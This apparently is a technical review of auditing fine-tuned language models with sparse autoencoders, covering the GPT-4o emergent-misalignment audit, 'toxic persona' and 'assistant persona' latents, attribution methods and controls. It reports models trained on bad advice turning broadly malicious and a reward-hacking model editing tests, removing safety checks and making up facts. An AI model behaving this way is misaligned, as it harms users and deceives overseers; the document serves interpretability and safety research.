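The 2024 experiments by Kissane and colleagues are the usual starting point for the claim that dictionaries still work after fine-tuning. The researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models, using the same general text, and then swapped the SAEs between versions. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base-model SAE did almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, though on Mistral it needed more active latents.

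Both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately on about 50 instructions and Mistral's answers to them than on general text, but the base-model SAE was still close to the chat-model one. Since neither SAE had been trained on conversations, the type of text seems to have mattered more than the checkpoint.

Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attributed this to the weights of its base and chat versions, which differ far more than those of other such pairs. Comparing weights takes little compute, so it is a good check before any work with SAEs. A small adapter trained on a narrow dataset will usually pass it easily.

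The other failure affected all the models. Fewer than 1 percent of activations are unusually large, and the swapped SAEs reconstructed these very badly. Kissane and colleagues left them out of most of their results because a few bad reconstructions also spoiled the predictions on later tokens. In the Qwen base model, all of these activations occurred at the marker that opens a text. In the chat version they were more than three times as common, and 71 percent occurred elsewhere in the first ten tokens, so an auditor who excludes only the opening marker would miss most of them.

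Large activations can also make a poor fit look excellent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance, largely because of these outliers. If w is that direction's share, the overall score is a weighted average:

FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

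SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total unexplained variance. The remaining directions also add little because they hold a tiny share of the total variance, but they contain nearly all the features an auditor cares about. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

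How much this matters depends on the release. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the dominant direction with the overall error in published dictionaries. The typical ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and nearly 99 for *Qwen-Scope*. The Qwen Team had removed extreme activations before training but did not give the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8 percent of activations, the ratio for *Qwen-Scope* fell to 1.03. Dropping only the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Computing the FVU with the dominant direction removed is safer and requires no retraining.

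### Why a good score proves little

Suppose an inherited dictionary leaves 20 percent of the parent's variance unexplained. Fine-tuning then adds a new component, unrelated to the existing ones, with 1 percent as much variance as the whole activation had before. The SAE misses it completely. The new score is

FVU = (20 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 20.8%

One percent is a large share for a single direction, about 41 times the average in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Yet few auditors would worry about a rise from 20 to 20.8 percent, since changing the sample of text could easily have a larger effect.

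If the component appears with the same strength on only one token in a hundred, the FVU rises even less, to 20.008 percent. The score could even improve, because fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more uniform. If that reduced the old error from 20 to 19, the FVU would be 20/101, or 19.8 percent, even though the new component would still be missing entirely.

A dominant direction makes a missed component even harder to detect from the variance explained. If the direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but leaves 20 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, the total variance explained is 99.40 percent. Adding a missed component worth 1 percent of the remaining variance lowers the total only to 99.37 percent.

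The splice test has the same weakness on ordinary text, since a mechanism for reckless medical advice contributes almost nothing to predicting an encyclopedia article. The test is more useful when the fine-tuned model answers the audit prompts with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in. If the harmful answers disappear but ordinary answers are still sound, the SAE has probably discarded something the behaviour depends on. If the harmful answers persist, either the reconstruction preserves the mechanism or later layers produce it.

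A large rise in reconstruction error is therefore much more informative than no change. It shows that the fine-tuned model's activations have moved away from what the dictionary can reconstruct. If the error is unchanged, a wholesale shift in the activations can be ruled out, but emergent misalignment and backdoors rarely require such a large shift.

### Similar activations, different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* seems to offer a more sensitive test. Its author fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks and compared its activations on the same text before and after. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the cosine similarity at layer 22 was 0.960, and no task or layer had a lower value. Encoding the same activations with the inherited dictionary of 262,000 latents lowered the similarity to 0.557. At layer 7, encoding lowered it from 0.996 to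 0.874.

The gap between the raw cosine of 0.96 and the latent similarity of 0.557 is partly a matter of scale. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and their difference is 28 percent as long as either one, which is large enough to contain a new mechanism. A large component common to both activations also keeps the raw cosine high, while the SAE's thresholds can turn a slight change into a latent switching on or off. A random change of the same size would lower the latent similarity too, so an auditor would need to measure that effect before drawing much from the 0.557 figure.

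Neither cosine measures how well the dictionary fits, because the raw cosine does not involve the SAE and the latent cosine ignores the reconstruction error. The study presents its result as agreeing with Kissane and colleagues on how fragile reconstruction is after fine-tuning. That is an odd reading of Kissane and colleagues' experiments, in which SAEs transferred well to two of the three models. Latents can change a great deal while the dictionary still reconstructs the activations, which is what an auditor would hope to see if fine-tuning had only re-weighted old features.

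Better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful dictionary. Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to detect AI-written text, then trained the Gemma Scope SAEs further on the resulting model. These SAEs left 3 to 5 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 15 percent for SAEs given the same extra training on the base model. At layer 22, they had about 7 active latents per token, compared with 74 for the base-model SAEs. But on the unseen test set, a classifier built on the fine-tuned model's SAEs had an AUC of 83.1, while one built on the base-model SAEs had 95.9.

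The fault probably lay with the fine-tuned detector rather than its dictionary. The detector itself scored 85.6 on that test set, so its SAEs had faithfully captured a model that generalised badly. The order was reversed on familiar data, where the fine-tuned model's SAEs scored 99.5 and the base model's scored 97.8. Training a model to give a one-word verdict may also simplify its activations, making them easier for any dictionary to reconstruct. Dugan and colleagues never applied the base model's SAEs unchanged to the fine-tuned model, so their results give little evidence of how well an inherited dictionary would have done. The results do show that an auditor can't choose between dictionaries on reconstruction alone.

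### When to refit

Refitting means continuing to train an existing SAE on a new model's activations. Kissane and colleagues refitted their Mistral base-model SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model. The refitted SAE reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, used fewer active latents, and handled the unusually large activations that had caused trouble before. They did not check whether its latents were as easy to interpret. Refitting takes little computation. Dugan and colleagues refitted 20 SAEs in 185 GPU-hours, or about nine GPU-hours each.

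Good reconstruction after so little data doesn't mean that the dictionary has converged. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, only 2 percent of latents closely matched one in the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. Those SAEs started from random values, whereas a refit starts from an existing dictionary and will keep many of its latents. The greater risk in a refit is that it improves reconstruction without learning the new feature. In 5 million tokens, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 appears 500 times, but one tied to an unknown trigger phrase may not appear at all, so the refitting text has to include the behaviour under audit.

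If the only available dictionary comes from the base model and the parent is an assistant, the best first step is to refit the dictionary to the parent on conversations, so that it may capture what chat training added. The auditor can then freeze it and apply it to both the parent and the fine-tuned model, which keeps the two readings comparable.

Refitting the dictionary to the fine-tuned model gives up that guarantee, because the latents can move. It is worth doing when the error rises on text that shows the behaviour, when the weights have changed unusually much, or when the audit depends on a late layer. It is also worth doing when every score looks fine but no latent accounts for the behaviour, because good scores don't rule out a missing direction. The auditor should keep the frozen dictionary for measuring activation shifts and use the refitted one to look for features the frozen one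 lacks. How far each latent moves during the refit also helps the auditor tell new features from old ones and find backdoors.

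## Finding the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI presented their audit of GPT-4o at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They had made the misaligned models they audited, so they knew what was wrong with each one and had a clean counterpart to compare it with. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* has since repeated their procedure on four open-weight models.

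To make the datasets, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. For a user who gets nosebleeds after the sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends an aspirin beforehand. The researchers also made datasets of secure and insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each dataset, updating all its weights instead of adding a small adapter. Every wrong dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

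The misalignment score is the percentage of malicious answers to 44 test prompts. Ten of the prompts concern health, and others ask how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rates each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. The team excluded refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers, and sampled replacements for them.

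### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their base-model SAE on middle-layer activations from 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The parent model in this audit is the chat version of GPT-4o.

To rank the SAE's 2.1 million latents, the researchers computed each one's activation shift on the 44 prompts, leaving out the system message, and averaged the shifts over nine misaligned models, eight trained on different sets of obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Latents are numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth largest average increase. Using a single misaligned model would also have placed the most relevant latents near the top.

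A large increase does not prove that a latent affects behaviour, so the team tested latents by steering with them and scoring the answers. Steering with all 2.1 million would have taken far too much compute, so they used only the first 1,000, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer.

The team tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of these made the parent model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

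The ten latents ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by size of increase, so the size of a shift is at best a rough guide to its importance. An auditor who steered with only the top 100 would have found four of the ten.

The order of the steering tests also favours mechanisms that the parent already had. A latent could reach the final set only if steering the parent with it caused misbehaviour. If fine-tuning had made a harmless latent for medical questions lead to reckless answers, steering the parent with it would only produce more talk about medicine. The latent would drop out at this stage, even if subtracting it from the fine-tuned model would have stopped the reckless answers.

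### The toxic persona latent

Finally, the team interpreted the ten latents by reading the web pages and chat conversations that activated each one most strongly, using OpenAI's o3 model to suggest descriptions. They also used the "logit lens", which compares a latent's decoder direction with the output vectors of the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect when used for steering, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. On web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. In one passage, a German pilot in the Second World War laughs with a corporal about firing on mansions. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), also gives the examples of a scheming villain from fan fiction and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. The latent often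 activated most strongly on ordinary words in such passages, which suggests that it responds more to the kind of speaker than to particular words.

In real chat conversations, the latent was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues measured its activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used another model, o3-mini, to pick out the jailbreaks that told the assistant to adopt a transgressive character. The latent's peak activation separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96 out of 1, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is the best evidence for calling this a "persona" latent. Other jailbreaks also ask for harmful material, for instance under the pretext of historical research, so a latent for harmful requests in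 general should not have separated the two groups so well.

Steering GPT-4o with the latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When a prompt offered the steered model one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. The logit lens gave weaker support, because the tokens closest to the latent included "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "allot" and "/car".

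All of these checks used the base model or the ordinary chat model, so they establish what the latent meant before the bad fine-tuning but don't directly test whether it meant the same thing afterwards. A complete change of meaning is unlikely, because the fine-tuned models' behaviour fits the label and subtracting the latent made them less misaligned. Examining the passages that activate the latent in the misaligned models would test this more directly.

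Some support for the persona explanation came from outside the dictionary. The team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers or insecure code, and it too became misaligned. The reasoning o3-mini writes before it answers sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (a character from a well-known jailbreak).

### Why bad advice would raise it

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning that rewards bad car advice can make that advice more probable by strengthening a character who would give it. That character also gives bad answers on other subjects, such as money and politics, so the misalignment becomes broad.

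They tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent and measuring its prediction loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every correct one. Strengthening this latent alone therefore makes incorrect advice easier to predict, so training on such advice can reduce the loss by strengthening it. The change in loss could also help screen data before fine-tuning. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, it distinguished incorrect from correct advice with a score of 0.91 out of 1 on a precision-recall measure, compared with 0.82 for single prompts.

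This experiment shows that the toxic persona direction can lower the loss on bad advice, but many other directions could too, and training may use those instead. The experiment does not compare the toxic persona with any direction missing from the dictionary.

### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. Latent #89 was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, #31 on sarcasm in reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their decoder directions are more similar than those of random pairs, but the latents are not duplicates. These latents also fit the training data, since much of the obviously wrong advice is cartoonish. The grader is told to count a harmful answer as misaligned even when the model seems to be joking, so a latent that makes the model joke about robbery can get a high misalignment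 score.

Wang and colleagues then graded the models on 179 prompts that covered more kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas steering with latent #31 did cause factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in #249, a latent for understatement. The insecure-code model was more likely to mention a desire for control and less likely to give incorrect answers.

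No fine-tuned model misbehaved in the same pattern as GPT-4o steered with any single latent. The misalignment seems to combine the effects of several latents, and Wang and colleagues say that explaining how the latents interact may require tracing the circuits that connect them.

Subtracting the toxic persona latent removed nearly all the misalignment from the insecure-code model but left more of it in the model trained on bad legal advice. The legal model may also have relied on other directions, or the coherence limit may have kept the steering too weak. OpenAI notes that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly, and compares adding a single vector to using a "blunt instrument". Incomplete suppression therefore doesn't prove that other directions are involved, but an auditor should still look for them.

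### Rises before the model misbehaves

The toxic persona latent also rose in some models that showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code, even mild misalignment appeared only when three quarters were bad. In both cases, the latent had already risen substantially when 5 percent of the answers (300 examples) were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

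Whether this counts as an early warning depends on what the auditor wants to detect. Across the advice and code datasets, the latent's shift perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. To an auditor using that shift to predict the current misalignment score, the models with 5 percent bad data could look like false alarms. They look like warnings because the team also trained models on more bad data and saw misalignment appear. Someone auditing a single model would not have that series. Scores on a behavioural test for insecure code also rose before the broad misalignment score did, so an auditor who knew the subject of the fine-tuning could have noticed a problem without an SAE.

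The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that showed reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests. The resulting model scored zero for misalignment. The toxic persona latent's activation still rose on the same 44 prompts, but less than in the broadly misaligned models.

This rise corresponded to a change in behaviour. Compared with a model trained on honest coding answers, the reward-hacking model more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that blocked its objective, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. Steering ordinary GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it remove safety checks and make up facts more often, but didn't increase its false answers about tools.

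So the team ranked the latents again, using prompts from these three tests. The top 100 included a latent for characters deceiving one another, which was the second strongest at producing the false answers about tools. Another latent, for descriptions of crimes, was the strongest at producing sabotage. Neither was among the original ten. The persona latent could alert an auditor to a change in the model, but finding the latents most closely tied to each new behaviour required prompts that elicited that behaviour.

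A latent can also remain elevated after most of the misaligned behaviour has disappeared. When the team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on roughly 120 correct answers about health, its misalignment score fell to 0.5 percent. The latent's activation also fell, but not to its original level. This model was still more likely to write insecure code than one fine-tuned on secure code instead of the health answers, so the remaining activation may have indicated incomplete repair.

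### Misaligned answers without the latent

In models fine-tuned on human-written data, the toxic persona latent showed little activity even when the misalignment score was high. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on vulnerable functions from public code, poor answers to mathematics problems, and flawed questions and answers on other subjects, along with harmless datasets for comparison. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some models gave many misaligned answers and many incoherent ones. A model trained on harmless Python code suggested keeping a neighbour off the lawn by asking politely, putting up a "no trespassing" sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning.

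The researchers think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. Bad human data caused only slightly more misalignment than harmless human data, and not consistently. Misalignment also rose and fell with incoherence. When the team applied their usual limit on incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset. They suspect the unfamiliar style of the text disrupts the model, which then produces odd answers that are occasionally malicious. Having GPT-4o minimally edit the human answers before training reduced both misalignment and incoherence, which supports this explanation.

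The similar results from harmless data are good evidence for the team's interpretation. They also cite the inactive latent, but this is weaker evidence because it assumes that emergent misalignment always involves the toxic persona. The team does not rule out that human data, especially more clearly malicious text, could cause true emergent misalignment.

The case shows the risk of monitoring a latent chosen using other models. An auditor who relied on its near-zero reading would have missed these answers, whatever produced them. The auditor could rank the latents again on the affected models to check whether others in the dictionary had changed. If none had, the cause could be in the reconstruction error or in later layers.

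### Ranking without the test prompts

The original ranking used prompts that researchers had already chosen because they revealed misalignment. Wang and colleagues call this an unfair advantage and tried the ranking again with 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The ten latents moved as follows:

| Latent | Rank on the 44 test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---:|---:|
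| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, a list short enough to read in full, but two of the ten latents would never have reached the steering stage. An auditor who had never heard of emergent misalignment could plausibly have noticed a latent for toxic characters in a model trained on car advice. But it would have ranked 58th, among many other labels, and the researchers already knew which latents mattered.

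Steering is also harder without the test prompts, since the auditor has no particular behaviour to score. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well their method would identify the causal latents then. An auditor without access to the fine-tuning data would have to use more general text. When the team tried to use latents to tell aligned from misaligned models, ordinary instructions worked less well than the prompts that elicit misalignment.

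### Latents that fell

The original audit examined only latents that had become more active. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, took the 1,000 latents whose activations had fallen most and added each back to the misaligned models. Several restored aligned behaviour. Of the ten most effective, seven concerned answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. Others were less obvious, such as latents for sad news and formal documents.

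The strongest was #-1, the latent with the largest fall. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, whereas each of the other nine increased incoherence. On web pages, it was most active on instructional and explanatory text. In chats, it was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other latent in the dictionary was more active. When the chat model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

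This is a good result for a base-model dictionary, which might have had no latent for the assistant's character. Chat training seems to have reused a direction the base model already had for explanatory prose. The match could still be partial, since part of the assistant's character could lie in directions missing from the dictionary.

Subtracting these latents from the original GPT-4o had much less effect. Many of those that best repaired the misaligned models could barely make the original misaligned, while the toxic persona and sarcasm latents could both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the behaviour and the assistant latents protect against it. But a strong push towards the assistant's usual style might also override the misalignment whatever its cause. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by steering alone, because adding a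 direction can repair a model even if losing that direction did not cause the problem.

The result also confirms the concern about testing the original model first. If the researchers had kept only the latents that could make the original model misbehave, they could have discarded some of those that best repaired the fine-tuned model.

### Attribution within a single model

Ranking latents by activation shift can select some that have nothing to do with the harmful behaviour and miss others that matter but shifted too little to reach the top 1,000. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular answer. This method needs only the misaligned model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

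Let x be the activation at one token of the prompt, x̄ the average activation over many prompts, and d a latent's decoder direction. L is the model's loss on an answer that it gave, which is lower when the answer is more probable. To measure how much the direction contributed, one could set the activation's extent along d to its average value and record how much the loss rises. That would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. Attribution estimates all of these changes from the gradient g, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in x:

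δ = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

The first factor measures how the loss changes along the direction, and the second measures how far the activation along that direction is above its average. If g · d is −0.5 and the activation is 0.8 above average, δ is 0.4. Setting the activation along the direction to its average would then raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the answer less probable, so the direction contributed to the answer.

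Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the prompt's tokens, do the same for a good answer to that prompt, and subtract the second average from the first. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on its tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. If g · d is 0.1 for the good answer, its δ is −0.08 and the difference is 0.48. They then average this difference over many pairs of answers and steer with the 100 latents with the highest averages.

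The researchers tested the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could increase or reduce misalignment than the top 100 by activation shift, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same with 148 pairs for another model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. This is a fair test of which ranking gives better candidates for steering, but the researchers acknowledge that attribution has a natural advantage because it selects latents by their estimated effect on the answer.

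The same latent ranked first in both cases. It also caused each problem most strongly, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate validation by 40 percent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent because it was most active on heated political argument in web text, and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme language. They found the overlap surprising. One possible reason is that a push towards extreme language makes many kinds of bad answer more likely. If so, the latent would be a powerful control but wouldn't explain much about either model in particular.

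### What attribution still takes from the dictionary

The formula uses the decoder direction d but not f, the latent's activation value. It measures the whole activation along each decoder direction and bypasses the encoder, so a threshold or top-64 rule can't remove any contribution. Even a component that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error can affect the result if it overlaps with a decoder direction.

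But the directions themselves still come from the old dictionary. Suppose that fine-tuning created a new direction u, of length 1, and that both the gradient and the activation's difference from average lie along it. A latent with a cosine of c to u then gets

δ(latent) = c² × δ(u)

because the overlap enters once through each factor. A latent with a cosine of 0.7 gets 49 percent of the true attribution. If the new direction spreads evenly over 100 latents at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 0.1 and gets only 1 percent. Its share of the activation shift, before any threshold, would have been 10 percent. Attribution therefore avoids the encoder's errors but dilutes a spread-out direction more.

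Overlap can also cause a latent to be credited with another's effect. If two latents have similar decoder directions and only one matters, both will get a high value, and steering with either may work. The estimate is also poor where the gradient changes a lot between the actual and the average activation, which is one reason Dupre la Tour and Mossing check their candidates by steering.

Attribution compares two answers from the same model, so it does not show what fine-tuning changed. The provocative latent might contribute just as much to the parent model's rare bad answers, so an auditor would still have to run the parent to attribute the change to fine-tuning. The auditor must also already know which answers count as bad to collect the pairs.

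### How favourable the test was

Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misalignment, a grader could recognise it easily, and a ready-made set of prompts reproduced it without much sampling. They also expected a brief fine-tune to change the model's representations very little, so they thought an ordinary SAE would be good enough. They suggest that an auditor might need other tools, such as crosscoders, after longer training.

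That expectation is reasonable, but the paper does not report the misaligned models' reconstruction scores, which would test it. Steering worked, which is indirect evidence that the dictionary still fitted, at least along the directions the researchers tried. The steering results do not show how much of the change from fine-tuning ended up in the reconstruction error.

The narrow training data also helped. When every example teaches bad advice, the directions behind the misalignment should be among the largest changes in the model. Broader training changes many things at once, so latents for new skills, styles and subjects could displace the misalignment latents from the top 1,000. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect that ranking latents by activation shift would find even fewer causal ones in that setting.

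## Separating misalignment from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's latents even when the data are harmless. After training on thousands of medical answers, a model's latents for medicine, long paragraphs and a confident tone may activate more strongly, whether the advice was good or bad. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by comparing misaligned versions of GPT-4o with their parent model, which mixes these ordinary changes with harmful ones. An auditor can separate the two with a benign model fine-tuned in the same domain, a sample of random latents, repeated training runs with different random seeds, and several bad datasets.

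Later audits of open models used most of these controls. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly repeated the GPT-4o audit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had made misaligned with bad medical advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues added Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and used bad medical, legal and security advice.

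### Which model each dictionary came from

Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the direct parents of the models they audited. Each SAE has 131,072 latents, with an average of 64 active per token, and was trained on 500 million activations. About 70 percent of the text was ordinary pre-training text, 30 percent was chat, and another 0.5 percent was insecure code and bad medical advice. The training data therefore included activations from the parent processing bad advice, but none from a model that had learned to give it.

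An auditor who doesn't know what went wrong could not choose that last 0.5 percent, but leaving it out may not matter much. Arditi and Chen compared four mixes of text for training SAEs on one Llama layer. SAEs trained on chat found misalignment latents well even without the bad examples, while an SAE trained only on pre-training text found substantially fewer. They call this result preliminary. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o worked with pre-training text alone, but it had 16 times as many latents and was trained on far more data.

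Vetter and colleagues reused the Llama and Qwen SAEs. For the Gemma models, they name the published suites but don't specify whether they used SAEs trained on the base models or on the instruction-tuned ones. Lieberum and colleagues trained mainly on base models but also released SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and McDougall and colleagues released both kinds for every Gemma 3 model. The Gemma results therefore can't show whether a base-model dictionary is good enough for this kind of audit.

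### A benign model from the same domain

To rank latents, Arditi and Chen ran both models on the medical questions from the fine-tuning data and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. They subtracted the parent's average from the fine-tuned model's to get a difference δ, and measured how closely it pointed along each latent's decoder direction:

sᵢ = cos(δ, dᵢ)

Like OpenAI's attribution method, this score doesn't use the encoder, but a direction spread over many latents still gives each of them only a low score. From the 200 highest-scoring latents, they picked ten per model that looked relevant to misalignment. Llama's ten included a latent for jailbreaks that tell the model to play an evil character, one for psychological manipulation and one for nonsense.

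The selected latents rose more after fine-tuning on bad medical advice than on good medical advice. But many also rose after good advice, by enough to surprise Arditi and Chen. An auditor who compared the good-advice model only with its base model could have seen latents for evil characters and manipulation rise, and wrongly concluded that the model was misaligned.

Nobody has established why this happens. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. In a comment on their post, a member of Betley's team proposed that narrow training makes a model less capable in general, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens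 others whose directions overlap with it, including harmful ones. This explanation might also apply here.

Vetter and colleagues built the control into the ranking itself. They fine-tuned each model once on bad advice and once on good advice from the same domain, and defined a latent's shift as the difference between those two models:

Δᵢ = average in the misaligned model − average in the benign model

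Suppose a latent for medical terms averages 0.1 in the parent model, 0.6 after fine-tuning on good advice and 0.7 after fine-tuning on bad advice, while a latent for manipulation averages 0, 0.05 and 0.25 in the same three models. The medical latent shifts more between the parent and the bad-advice model (0.6, compared with 0.25), but the manipulation latent shifts more between the good-advice and bad-advice models (0.2, compared with 0.1).

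This subtraction can also remove too much. If fine-tuning on any data weakens the assistant's character, and bad data causes misalignment by building on that weakening, the subtraction removes a change that the misalignment depends on. An auditor should rank the latents both with and without the subtraction, and look closely at those that rank high in only one list.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, matched the two datasets even more closely. They took a dataset of answers that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned four models on each version, with three seeds. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 percent, and the safe ones at most 0.5 percent. But the distance that fine-tuning moves a model's activations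 is poor evidence of harm. Along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, the safe answers moved the Llama models' activations 72 percent as far as the reckless answers did, and the Qwen models' activations 65 percent as far.

The auditor has to test the control model's behaviour as well, because training on harmless data can still produce a misaligned model. In the same study, training on school mathematics problems pushed Mistral 7B above a misalignment rate of 6 percent, the researchers' threshold for danger, at nine checkpoints. A dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, meant to cause emergent misalignment, didn't cause it in any of the four models.

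Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base cannot reveal a flaw that both share. When Nghiem and colleagues started fine-tuning from models that were already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on clean models never raised an alarm, because it measured only change from the starting point.

### Random latents

Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned all four models that Vetter and colleagues tested. These models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for the benign models. Between 7 and 27 percent of latents shifted. The researchers examined the 200 of these that rose most in each domain and found that most related to prompt structure, particular tokens, or similar matters.

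They selected 126 candidates across the four models, mainly by label, and steered aligned models with each. Twenty-five (20 percent) caused misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. The strongest, a Gemma 3 latent for jailbreaks in which the user demands an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning.

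Steering strongly along almost any direction can disrupt a model, and some disrupted answers will look malicious. Without a control, an auditor could mistake this general effect for something specific to the chosen latents. Vetter and colleagues therefore also steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same top-200 lists. The table gives the highest misalignment rate each latent reached within the coherence limit, averaged across latents.

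| Model | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The comparison slightly favours the selected latents because the researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, but this is very unlikely to explain gaps of 16 to 77 times. They report no random-latent figure for Gemma 3, the model with the most dramatic result.

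The random latents came from the lists of large shifts, so this control tests only the choice of latents by label. Testing whether a large shift makes a latent more likely to matter would require random latents from the whole dictionary. Arditi and Chen drew 100 such latents, but used them to compare shifts, not steering effects.

Their cosine ranking needs such a baseline because large dictionaries produce matches by chance. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with any given vector. The ten latents that Arditi and Chen selected for Llama had cosines of 0.079 to 0.134, so all exceed that level, some only slightly. But real decoder directions are not spread evenly, so chance matches could well have higher cosines than random directions would.

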